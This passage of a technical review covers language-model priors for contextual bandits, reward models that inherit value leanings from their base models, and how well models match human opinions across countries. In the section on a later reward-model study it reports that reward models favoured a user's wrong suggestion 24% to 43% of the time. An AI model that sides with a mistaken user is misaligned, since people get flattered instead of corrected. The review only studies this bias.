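$$B_0 = \sqrt{(\theta_0 - \theta^*)^\top A_0\,(\theta_0 - \theta^*)}$$

This is the distance between the prior's centre and the truth, multiplied up in the directions where the prior is most confident. After t real choices, the error in the estimated weights, measured in the same way but with the real evidence included, is with high probability at most β_t + B₀. The term β_t comes from the noise in real feedback. The usual analysis of LinUCB then gives

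$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim (\beta_T + B_0)\sqrt{Td}$$

where d is the number of weights and the symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithms.

An empty start has θ₀ = 0 and A₀ = I, so its prior error is just the length of θ*. The warm start therefore has the better bound if

$$B_0 < \|\theta^*\|$$

If a single weight has a true value of 0.5, the empty start's prior error is also 0.5. With 100 simulated answers about a feature of size 1, A₀ is about 100 and B₀ is ten times the error in θ₀, so θ₀ must be within 0.05 of the true value for B₀ to be no larger than the empty start's error. With 10,000 simulated answers, θ₀ must be within 0.005.

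Random mistakes can meet that requirement because they average out as fast as it tightens, but a systematic error can't. Bayley and colleagues write the weights that fit the simulated users as θ* + Δ, where Δ is the misalignment, so more simulated answers bring θ₀ closer to θ* + Δ, not to θ*. In the example, a misalignment of 0.05 makes B₀ about 0.5 with 100 answers and 5 with 10,000. Zou and Liu's repeated answers had a similar problem, since averaging did not remove the error they shared.

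A warm start can violate the condition and still help. The condition compares two upper bounds on regret, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee less regret. Bayley and colleagues acknowledge that proving when warm starts fail would also require a lower bound. The upper bound for warm starts also leaves out much of the benefit of good pretraining, which is that the agent needs fewer real choices to learn the weights.

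### Estimating the misalignment

To test the theory, Bayley and colleagues needed the true weights, which they approximated by fitting a model to the real survey answers. They then calculated B₀ for each language model with 10,000 uncorrupted simulated answers:

| | Vaccines: prior error | Vaccines: regret reduction (%) | Immigration: prior error | Immigration: regret reduction (%) | Travel: prior error | Travel: regret reduction (%) |
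| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.5 | 26.9 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 46.2 | 10.6 | 59.2 | −1.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.0 | 9.5 | 57.1 | 0.0 | 28.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 56.9 | 0.2 | 28.9 | −2.5 |

Within each survey, the models with smaller prior errors always reduced regret more. The consistency is impressive, although the four immigration results are too close together for their order to mean much. Prior errors can't be compared across surveys, since the travel survey has the smallest errors but the vaccine survey has the largest gains.

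Bayley and colleagues did not estimate the other side of the condition, the length of θ*. For GPT-4o's warm start to meet the condition on the vaccine survey, that length would have to exceed 44, which seems unlikely for weights that predict a reward between 0 and 1. The warm start still helped, so their estimate seems useful for ranking language models but not for deciding whether any of them beats a cold start.

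The bigger practical difficulty is that the estimate uses real answers, which an agent doesn't have at the cold start. A company could get some from a pilot survey, but it could also use those answers to fit a population prior directly. In the Agentic-Priors tests, priors fitted to even small surveys were as good as the language model's.

Checking whether more simulated users make results worse may be an easier way to spot systematic error in their answers. On the vaccine survey, all four models reduced regret more with 10,000 simulated answers than with 1,000. On the immigration survey, all four did worse with 10,000, and GPT-4o's gain fell from 1.8% to 0.5%. The theory predicts this decline when the simulated answers are systematically wrong. Detecting it still takes real feedback, but an agent could run two versions side by side, one trained on more simulated answers than the other, and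 drop whichever does worse.

The other surveys also show that the vaccine thresholds do not generalize. On the immigration survey with 10,000 answers, average regret was higher than with an empty start for all four models when 30% of the answers were reversed, though the uncertainty was large. On the travel survey, GPT-4o's answers still gave a small gain with half of them reversed.

Without any added errors, pretraining on answers from Qwen's simulated holidaymakers raised regret slightly, by 1.4% to 2.5% depending on the number of answers. The prompt may have contributed, because it opened by stating that some states had recently passed policies that weaken democratic principles. This could have led the models to give politics more weight than people do when they plan a holiday.

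A warm start that works today may also stop working when the provider updates the model. Bayley and colleagues generated answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo in early 2025 and repeated the process that autumn. With 1,000 simulated answers, the regret reduction fell from 17.6% to 7.2% on vaccines and from 13.0% to 0.9% on immigration. The vaccine results with 10,000 answers look unreliable because they are identical to the last digit in both versions at every noise level. This suggests that somebody copied one set into the other's table.

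### Strength and direction

The number of simulated answers acts as a strength setting. If a prior counts as m observations and its centre is off by e, then after n real observations of the same kind the remaining error is

$$\frac{m}{m+n}\,e$$

With m = 10, ten real observations halve the error. With m = 1,000, it takes a thousand.

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) separately varies the strength and direction of the priors in a system that sends each prompt to one of three language models. The priors come from benchmark data, not from a language model's guesses about people, and an automated judge supplies the rewards. The experiment therefore has no bearing on whether language models understand preferences, but it shows how a prior's strength affects performance. Priors fitted to representative data reduced median regret by 17% when they counted as 10 observations, 21% at 100 and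 29% at 1,000. Priors that swapped the scores of the strongest and cheapest models did harm, and giving them more weight made it worse because real feedback took longer to override them.

Priors fitted only to maths questions also beat starting without a prior, even though the three models scored about equally on those questions. This seems to contradict the vaccine survey, where uninformative answers were harmful. However, Taberner-Miller tuned the agents with and without a prior separately, which left the agent without one with an exploration setting five times as high, so some of the improvement may come from exploring less.

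ParetoBandit also limits the damage from a bad prior by multiplying old evidence, including the prior, by 0.997 at each step. This leaves 37% of the original weight after 333 steps and 5% after 1,000. Even a very strong prior therefore fades, but real evidence also fades at the same rate.

### Adjusting the weight as feedback arrives

Another remedy is to keep consulting the language model and trust it only as far as its predictions turn out right. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, had GPT-4o-mini predict the rewards of the options that the agent did not choose. LinUCB treats each prediction as a fraction w of a real observation. The model also predicts the reward of the chosen option before seeing the outcome, and a running average E of its squared errors sets the weight:

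$$w = \lambda\, e^{-\eta E}$$

Here λ is the maximum weight and η determines how quickly errors reduce it.

They tested this on a news dataset with five articles per round, where the agent earns a reward for picking the one the reader clicked. After 100 rounds, regret was 32 without a language model. Adding one raised regret to 35 with a generic prompt that asked what reward each unchosen option would have produced. The same model lowered regret to 26 when the prompt showed the reader's recent articles and asked how likely the reader was to click each candidate. Both versions used a constant weight of 0.1. The generic prompt tended to produce vague predictions between 0.2 and 0.5.

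With the better prompt and the calibration gate, regret was 33, so the gate eliminated the gain. Pershin and colleagues think the gate was too strict and pushed the weight below 0.02 by the end, but that does not fit their other figures. The average error settled between 0.05 and 0.08. With their settings (λ = 0.3, η = 10), the formula gives weights of 0.13 to 0.18 for those errors, which are higher than the constant weight that worked better.

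A more basic weakness of the gate is that, when clicks are rare, a low error doesn't prove that the language model can predict a reader's preferences. Only about 38% of rounds contained an article that the reader had clicked, so any given article had about an 8% chance of being the right one. Always predicting 8%, without any information about the reader, would give an average squared error of about 0.07, which is within the observed range. A better gate would compare the language model's error with that of a constant guess.

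These figures are small and all come from a single run. An agent that picked articles at random would have a regret of about 30, so plain LinUCB had not yet learned anything useful. The best version beat random picking by about four clicks.

In a second test, the agent decided whether to eat mushrooms, with a heavy penalty for poisonous ones. Regret rose from 265 to 295 with the generic prompt and to 365 when the prompt's history also described the mushrooms. The researchers did not try simply asking whether each mushroom was safe.

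A constant weight has a lasting cost as well. According to Pershin and colleagues' analysis, if an option has n real observations and m predictions with a systematic error b, the estimate is off by roughly

$$\frac{mw}{n+mw}\,b$$

If the agent chooses five articles equally often and w is 0.1, this comes to 29% of b, no matter how long the agent runs. The share is higher for an option that the language model underrates, because the agent seldom picks it and so collects little evidence against the prediction. Shrinking w over time removes this problem.

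*LLM-PriorCB* again uses the language model only before learning begins. The model estimates rewards from text descriptions of contexts and actions, and the method condenses these estimates into a separate prior for each action. LinUCB then starts from these priors and learns from real feedback. The regret guarantee again depends on the prior's error. On film recommendations and on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the method had lower regret than LinUCB without a prior, CBLI, and a language model that chose actions itself.

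There is also some evidence against having a language model decide each round. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary bandits given text as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, were about as accurate as language-model bandits or better, at a fraction of the cost. The language-model bandits did better on some synthetic tasks with complicated or language-based rewards. None of these tests involved a warm start.

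### A test on live users

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, tried language-model priors on readers of Naver Webtoon, a South Korean comics platform. The platform advertises its comics with comments from other readers, and the agent chooses which ten to show. The cold start is for new comments, not new users, and a bad choice does little harm beyond a missed click.

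The agent uses Thompson sampling. For each comment it keeps a probability distribution over the click rate, draws one value at random from each distribution, and shows the comments with the highest draws. Comments with little evidence have wide distributions, so their draws are sometimes high enough for them to be shown. The agent keeps separate distributions for eight groups of readers, defined by gender and age.

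GPT-4.1 read each comment and estimated its click rate, μ. The prior counted as 40 views, of which a share μ led to clicks. One version, the Gender Prior, adjusted μ for how much the comment should appeal to men or women. Another, the Content Prior, raised μ for comments that express what is distinctive about the comic. A third group of readers got a uniform prior, which treated every click rate as equally likely. Each group had about 595,000 readers, and the test ran for four weeks in March and April 2026.

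Overall, the Gender Prior raised the click rate from 1.82% to 1.85%, a relative gain of 1.5% that was not statistically significant. The Content Prior lowered it by 5.7%, which was significant. With either prior, readers who clicked were slightly more likely to go on and read the comic, but neither difference was significant.

The priors did better on comments with few views. On comments with 10 to 49 views, the Gender Prior raised clicks by 9.5% and the Content Prior by 7.8%. Neither produced a significant gain on comments with under 10 views, where a prior should matter most, although the data were also thinnest there. Beyond 200 views, the Gender Prior still raised clicks by 3.1%, while the Content Prior lowered them by 4.2%. These comparisons are not quite like for like, because each prior also affects which comments reach 50 or 200 views.

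The scores were badly calibrated as click rates. The prompt told GPT-4.1 that typical comments should score between 0.10 and 0.30, which is 6 to 17 times the actual rate. Lee and colleagues didn't correct the scale and checked only whether higher scores were associated with more clicks. Higher gender-adjusted scores were, but the association was weak for the unadjusted scores and unclear for the content scores.

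An error of scale matters because it determines how long a mistake lasts. Suppose readers click each of two comments 1.8% of the time, but the first has a score of 0.4 and the second 0.1. Their expected click rates start at 40% and 12%. If the agent shows only the first comment, it needs about 120 views to bring that comment's expected click rate down to 12%.

The median comment had only 12 views in a week, so with the prior's strength set at 40, the language model's score makes up over three-quarters of the evidence for a typical comment. That share doesn't fall over time, because the agent adds only the last seven days of feedback to a prior that stays at full strength. Lee and colleagues chose the strength of 40 to make the priors' effects visible rather than to get the most clicks. Both priors led the agent to show fewer distinct comments than the uniform prior did.

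The Gender Prior's small overall gain came mainly from men and boys, with a rise of 13.8% among boys aged 17 or under. No group of women or girls showed a significant change. The Content Prior reduced clicks by 5.6% to 9.3% among women aged 18 to 37.

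## Reward models that keep the values of their base model

In the Naver test, Lee and colleagues set the strength of the prior by counting GPT-4.1's guess about a comment as 40 views. Chatbot training also contains a prior, but nobody sets its strength. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers build a reward model from an existing language model and use it to score the chatbot's answers. The scores should reflect the raters' judgements, but they also depend on which language model the developers started from.

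### How pretraining becomes a prior

A language model converts a prompt x and an answer y into a long list of numbers, h(x, y), and its last layer converts h into a score for every possible next token. As *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes, developers make a reward model by replacing that last layer with one that outputs a single number. They usually start from an instruction-tuned model, meaning one that already follows requests. With w for the new layer's weights, the reward is

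$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

Raters then compare pairs of answers, and training minimises the log-loss of the Bradley-Terry model on their choices. This loss contains no explicit prior. But raters see only a tiny share of all possible answers, and h determines how their choices carry over to the rest. Suppose training changes only w. A single step then changes the reward of some other answer y′ by

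$$\Delta r(y') = \eta\,(1 - p)\,(h^+ - h^-) \cdot h(y')$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ belong to the answer the rater picked and the one they rejected, η is the step size, and p is the probability the model already gave to the rater's pick. If a rater picks an answer about helping a friend, the reward for "love" rises to the extent that its numbers line up with that answer's numbers, and pretraining largely fixed how well they do. The covariance matrix in Agentic-Priors had a similar role, but Arcanjo and colleagues could widen it, whereas a reward model has no such setting. In practice training also changes h, but it starts from the values that the base model supplies.

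### The base model as a prior over texts

The chatbot itself also starts from a pretrained model, and there the prior is explicit. It is the reference model, here written π₀, in the training objective from the first section. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the policy with the highest value of this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

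where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, is short. The objective equals

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z$$

and since Z does not depend on π, the best choice is to make π equal to π*. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if other answers were nearly as good.

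This has the form of Bayes' rule, with texts as the hypotheses and the reward in the role of evidence. It holds exactly only for the ideal policy. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training early, which also keeps the model near its starting point.

A base model can therefore influence a chatbot twice, through π₀ and through r. Suppose the starting model answers a question with "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 30%, and the penalty weight β is 0.5. If the reward model scores both words equally, the odds of "love" over "freedom" stay at 2 to 1. If the reward model comes from the same base model and scores "love" 0.5 higher, the odds rise to 5.4 to 1. Changing β affects how much π₀ matters but does not correct r.

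### Asking for the greatest thing ever

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a direct way to examine r. They gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This finds the best and worst one-token answers with certainty, without sampling. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

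In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this observation systematically on ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. For this test, they scored words from two psychological dictionaries instead of every token, to keep the computation manageable. One dictionary lists words for agency (pursuing individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (forming and keeping relationships, such as "friends" and "love"). The other covers the moral foundations of authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

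The 54 prompts combine three adjectives, three time or place phrases and three ways of requesting one word, for both the best and the worst thing. Because they are all rewordings of two questions, they test whether the result holds across wordings but not across subjects.

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did as answers to "the greatest thing", while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing". This suggests that the rankings reflect values, because a model that simply scored familiar words highly would rank them high for both questions. Of the moral foundations, only care showed the same kind of reversal. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did for both questions, so that difference is hard to interpret as valuing authority more.

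The difference Christian and colleagues report is moderate, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference is also only relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

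Comparing published models does not rule out other explanations. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 to 8 billion, so size differs along with family. Some of the ten models also share a developer and training data, so they are fewer than ten independent cases.

### Tracing the difference back

If the reward models got this difference from their base models, the base models should show it too. Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and ranked 82 nouns by their probability as the next word. Llama ranked agency words higher in prompts about the best thing, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and both patterns reversed in prompts about the worst thing. The difference appeared in the instruction-tuned versions and also in the purely pretrained ones, so the companies' later tuning did not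 create it.

They also compared the models across their whole shared vocabulary of about 85,000 tokens. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

$$r_{1 \to 2}(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Training model 1 on this reward would produce model 2. Llama was not trained from Gemma, but the formula expresses the differences between them as a reward that can be compared with a reward model's scores.

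The unweighted log-ratio overemphasizes junk tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 10% to 50% has a log-ratio of only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the junk token a score of about 0.000003 and the word 0.48. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten authority words, such as "obedience" and "duty". The weighted score recovered those words at least as well as any alternative they tried.

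Going from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token. "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol in the comparison with the smallest Gemma. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model:

| Llama 3.2 3B compared with | Score for "Freedom" | Score for "Love" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 |

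"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, which included Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. So larger base models are not closer to agreement, at least on this question. The analysis doesn't identify what in pretraining made the two families differ.

Another reason for caution about rewards derived from a language model's probabilities is that they generalise worse than those of a model with its own scoring layer. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, 2026) examines the causes of this gap. These rewards are good evidence of what two base models have in common with their reward models, but a poor substitute for testing the reward models themselves.

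### Training on the same comparisons

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both the same way, with two passes through the same set of about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score the full vocabulary.

This is the study's cleanest test of a prior. The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies, but it never closed. If the comparisons alone had determined the rewards, the models would have ended up with the same ranking. As they moved towards each other, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowered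 its score for "accuracy".

The ranks of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training, after roughly 51,000 comparisons (16 per step) and before the models had seen the whole dataset once. The rest of training, including the second pass, hardly reduced the gap. Other rankings were still changing when these settled. After 4,000 steps, about 87% of token pairs in the Llama-based model were in the same order as at the end.

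To see whether more data would reduce the gap, they trained further models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. The amount of data affected the gap, while its source made little difference. They estimate that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more, though two other sets of models did not fit this estimate.

| Base models compared | Comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
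| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, regularised | Over 630,000 | Large |

A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. On the Skywork data, its distance from the others did not shrink during training and may have grown. The gap between it and the Llama-based model remained even at 106,000 comparisons.

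Another research group trained the regularised models, keeping the original next-token layer and adding a penalty for losing the ability to generate text. That penalty keeps h close to its pretrained state, so it may act like a narrower prior. This explanation is plausible but untested, since these models also differ from the others in their data and training procedure.

### What the 100,000 comparisons measure

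The figure of 100,000 comes from small models and one family of value words. It also partly reflects the content of the comparisons, since most preference data concerns whether an answer is helpful or correct, and very little of it compares love with freedom. Comparisons that all address one point can have a far larger effect. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained reward models on just 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful answers in a narrow field. On 799 test pairs, these models chose the harmful answer far more often than language models trained on the same pairs.

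That is somewhat encouraging for an agent with a single user. The owner of a tidying robot might make twenty comparisons about keepsakes, but will never make 100,000. It is an open question how many targeted comparisons would offset the lean a reward model inherits from its base model.

More data also fails to remove a lean if the training method keeps the starting model as a prior over texts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it uses the same formula for π*. If a share q of comparisons favours answer A over answer B, training to the optimum gives

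$$\ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \ln \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{q}{1 - q}$$

When q is a half, the last term is zero, so the model keeps its starting preference however much balanced data it is trained on. If the model starts with odds of 9 to 1 for A and β is 0.5, three-quarters of the comparisons must favour B to make the odds even. A reward model has no π₀ in its loss, so enough balanced comparisons between A and B would give them equal scores. The reward model's prior matters mainly for answers that raters never compared.

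Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in an experiment with political survey questions, reported in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They first fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican majority answers, so the preferences came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The copies then sided with the Democratic majority anywhere from almost never to almost always. DPO on a balanced set left each copy close to where it started, and the most extreme copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, reset every copy with a mixture between 40% and 60%.

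Whether more preference data can remove a base model's values therefore depends on how the base model is used in training. More data can override the prior that a reward model gets from its base model on questions that the data covers. When the base model is the reference policy in KL-regularised training, the data must also favour the opposing values.

### From one word to behaviour

Ranking single words shows only a small part of what a reward model rewards. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, using a technique from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The same qualitative patterns appeared, which is preliminary evidence that the result extends beyond single words. Nobody has shown that it holds for a paragraph of advice, where a reward model also scores accuracy, tone and length.

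Christian and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring tokens will shape the behaviour of chatbots trained on these rewards. The formula for π* supports this for the prompts they used, but they did not train a chatbot to check, or use a reward model to control an agent that takes actions. A communion-leaning reward model might score a tidying robot's plans higher for keeping family photographs, but ranking "love" above "freedom" is weak evidence of that, because the plans would also differ in many other ways that affect their scores.

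The study also did not establish which of the two families is wrong. If two reward models trained on the same comparisons give different rewards, at least one of them, and possibly both, departs from what the raters would say. Finding out which would require the raters' own answers to the same questions. Reward models may also fit people other than the raters poorly, and Elle, in *Reward Model Perspectives*, finds that this is so for several demographic groups.

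### Other evidence that the base model matters

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, reached a similar conclusion about language models with a very different method. They used short scenes in which someone has baked a cake, say, and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model learns how many stars out of five the expert would give and picks what the expert would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". A model of polite speech from cognitive science then explains the picks by a weighted sum of three utilities:

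$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The terms stand for conveying the true rating, making the baker feel good, and appearing to have a certain mix of honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights ω at regular points during preference training. This is the inverse planning of the earlier sections, applied here to the language model's goals.

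One experiment trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two feedback datasets, using both DPO and PPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Models trained on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, put more weight on information than those trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness. But with either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen ended up putting more weight on information than Llama did, and less on how the speaker comes across.

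The timing matches the reward-model results, in that the models change quickly at first and then a gap remains. However, each model received only one pass of preference training, so the gap might have closed with more training. Both also started from instruction-tuned versions, and the purely pretrained versions were not tested, so the difference could have come from the companies' own tuning.

One measure, the balance between appearing informative and appearing kind, did converge under PPO, where all four combinations of model and dataset ended near the same point. Under DPO, Qwen stayed well apart from Llama. PPO requires a separate reward model, and every PPO run used ArmoRM, one of the Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues tested. This shared reward model may have pulled different base models towards the same values. If so, a reward model could pass its base model's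 values to a chatbot built on a different base model.

Later training can also change a single model's values a great deal. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ranked 265 values in Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish every training stage, using answers to nearly 44,000 queries. The ranking changed considerably during supervised instruction fine-tuning and again during DPO, but hardly at all during the final reinforcement learning. Values related to safety rose during fine-tuning and fell during DPO. Many of the shifts tracked the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so the 265 values did not all change independently. Because only one base model was tested, it is unclear whether a different one would have ended up with the same ranking.

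No independent group seems to have repeated the agency and communion test. The closest check is *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models for other faults. Three of them came from the same Skywork training procedure but had different base models, so comparing them can show whether the base model matters. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model then favoured the wrong answer 31% of the time, the Qwen-based model of the same size 24%, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-based model 43%. The base model family made a difference here, but size made a larger one, and the test measured agreement with a mistaken user, which is a different fault from ranking freedom above love.

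Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases without further preference training. They averaged the difference in h between two kinds of answers, such as hesitant and direct ones, and subtracted that direction from h before the reward model computed its score. This reduced biases about length, hesitancy and the order of options, and lowered average accuracy on a standard benchmark by less than a point. It did not work for the bias towards agreeing with users, because the same direction also carried information needed to score answers when the user was right. A preference for communion may be just as hard to remove this way, since a reward model also has to recognise friendship and family to score ordinary advice.

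## Whose preferences the prior describes, and whether the skew reaches behaviour

Language models learn from the people who wrote their training text and the people who rated their answers, and an agent's next user may have little in common with either group. Reward models inherit a skew towards agency or communion from their base models, so a prior over what someone wants from a car could be skewed too. Agentic-Priors has a language model express trade-offs in money, and two of the datasets used to test it come close to a natural experiment on this.

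### One car survey, two countries

In 2012 and 2013, new-car buyers in the United States and in three Chinese cities answered the same survey. Each buyer chose among three cars 15 times, and the cars differed in price, running cost, acceleration, engine type and the brand's home country. Arcanjo and colleagues used the same language model for the US and Chinese responses, with nearly the same prompt apart from the currency, the units and the facts in the buyer's profile. Random guessing among three cars is right a third of the time and has a log-loss of 1.099.

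| | US: accuracy | US: log-loss | China: accuracy | China: log-loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformed prior | 33.6 | 1.101 | 36.3 | 1.100 |
| Language model, no profile | 56.5 | 0.962 | 44.6 | 1.077 |
| Language model, with profile | 52.3 | 0.989 | 43.6 | 1.150 |
| Population prior, with profile | 64.1 | 0.789 | 50.1 | 0.987 |
| Population prior, no profile, after 12 choices | 72.8 | 0.659 | 55.3 | 0.923 |

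With a profile, the language-model prior picked the right car more often than the uninformed prior in both countries. Its log-loss improved for American buyers but got worse for Chinese buyers. The language model may have learned more about American buyers' preferences, but this difference alone doesn't show that.

The evidence for that is thin. The worsening in China is far from statistically significant (p = 1.000 after correction for multiple tests), and without a profile the language model's prior did slightly better there than the uninformed one. Every method except the uninformed prior also predicted Chinese buyers less accurately than American ones. Even a population prior, fitted to other Chinese buyers' real choices and then updated on 12 of the person's own, was right only 55% of the time, against 73% in the United States. The language model achieved 61% of the population prior's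 gain in accuracy in the United States and 53% in China, which is not a large difference.

Less predictable buyers could produce this pattern without any cultural misunderstanding. If a prior gives one of two cars a 70% chance and 75% of American buyers choose it, the log-loss is 0.57, better than the 0.69 from a 50/50 guess. If only 55% of Chinese buyers choose it, the log-loss is 0.74, worse than a 50/50 guess, even though most of them still choose the car the prior rates as more likely. Arcanjo and colleagues fixed the weight on cost at −1 in both countries, so they did not allow for buyers in one country choosing less consistently.

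The age of the survey may also matter. Unlike the prompts for the London trips and the electric-car survey, the prompts for these two datasets do not give the year. Electric cars and domestic brands have become far more common in China since 2013, so a language model could describe today's buyers correctly and still mispredict the ones in the data.

The language model was Qwen3-32B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, which also counts against the simple explanation that a Western model misjudged Chinese buyers. But the prompts were in English, and Arcanjo and colleagues tested other language models only on the American half of the data, so the results can't show whether an American model would have done worse on the Chinese half.

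### Default answers and answers on request

Larger studies have compared language models with opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans and recorded the probability that nine models gave to each answer. They compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups, using the score

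$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

N is the number of possible answers. W is the average number of steps that probability must move along the answer scale to turn the model's distribution into the group's. A perfect match scores 1.

On most topics, the models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. The base model davinci matched very conservative and very liberal Americans equally well (both 0.77). The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, especially the very conservative (0.66, against 0.71 for the very liberal). None of the nine models represented widowed people, Mormons or the over-65s well. The models' political lean also varied by topic, and models that were generally liberal gave conservative answers about religion.

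Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same across countries with 2,556 questions and one model from Anthropic. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

These are default answers, given when the prompt names nobody. A prior over a user's preferences depends on how well the model predicts a particular person, and a model with strong leanings of its own could in principle predict other people perfectly well. Santurkar and colleagues also found that telling a model which group to imitate usually helped a little but removed none of the gaps. Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country moved the answers towards that country's, sometimes much too far. For example, about 31% of Russians said that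 sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% said it is acceptable. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave 74% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable".

For Russian users, that would be a much worse prior than giving each of the four options 25%. The 42% who find it acceptable would alone add 2.2 to the average log-loss, while the total under the uniform prior would be 1.39. Asking the questions in Russian still produced answers closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

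### Patience and the language of the prompt

Language makes some difference to how patient a model's choices look. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) had GPT choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, and estimated its yearly discount rate δ, where a dollar due in a year is worth 1/(1 + δ) today. The estimate was between 1.72 and 1.95 in languages that mark the future tense weakly, and between 1.95 and 2.21 in languages that mark it strongly. At the midpoints of those ranges, a dollar due in a year is worth about 35 cents today in the first group of languages and 32 in the second. Researchers have reported a difference in the same direction among human speakers, but GPT was notably less patient than people in both groups of languages.

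Qwen3 models erred in the opposite direction. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire that measures impatience by a number k, where a reward due in D days keeps 1/(1 + kD) of its value. For people without an addiction, k is about 0.013, so a reward due in 30 days keeps 72% of its value. For Qwen3-8B, k was 0.0016, so the same reward keeps 95%. Asking the model to play a heroin user multiplied its k by 1.6, which is close to the roughly twofold difference between heroin patients and the comparison group. Even in that role, the model's k was still several times lower than an ordinary person's.

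This resembles the errors in stated trade-offs, where language models were better at signs than at magnitudes. An agent that used Qwen3-8B's answers to decide whether its user should wait for a cheaper ticket would wait far too readily, although it would adjust roughly correctly for the difference between two users.

### A typical person in place of a population

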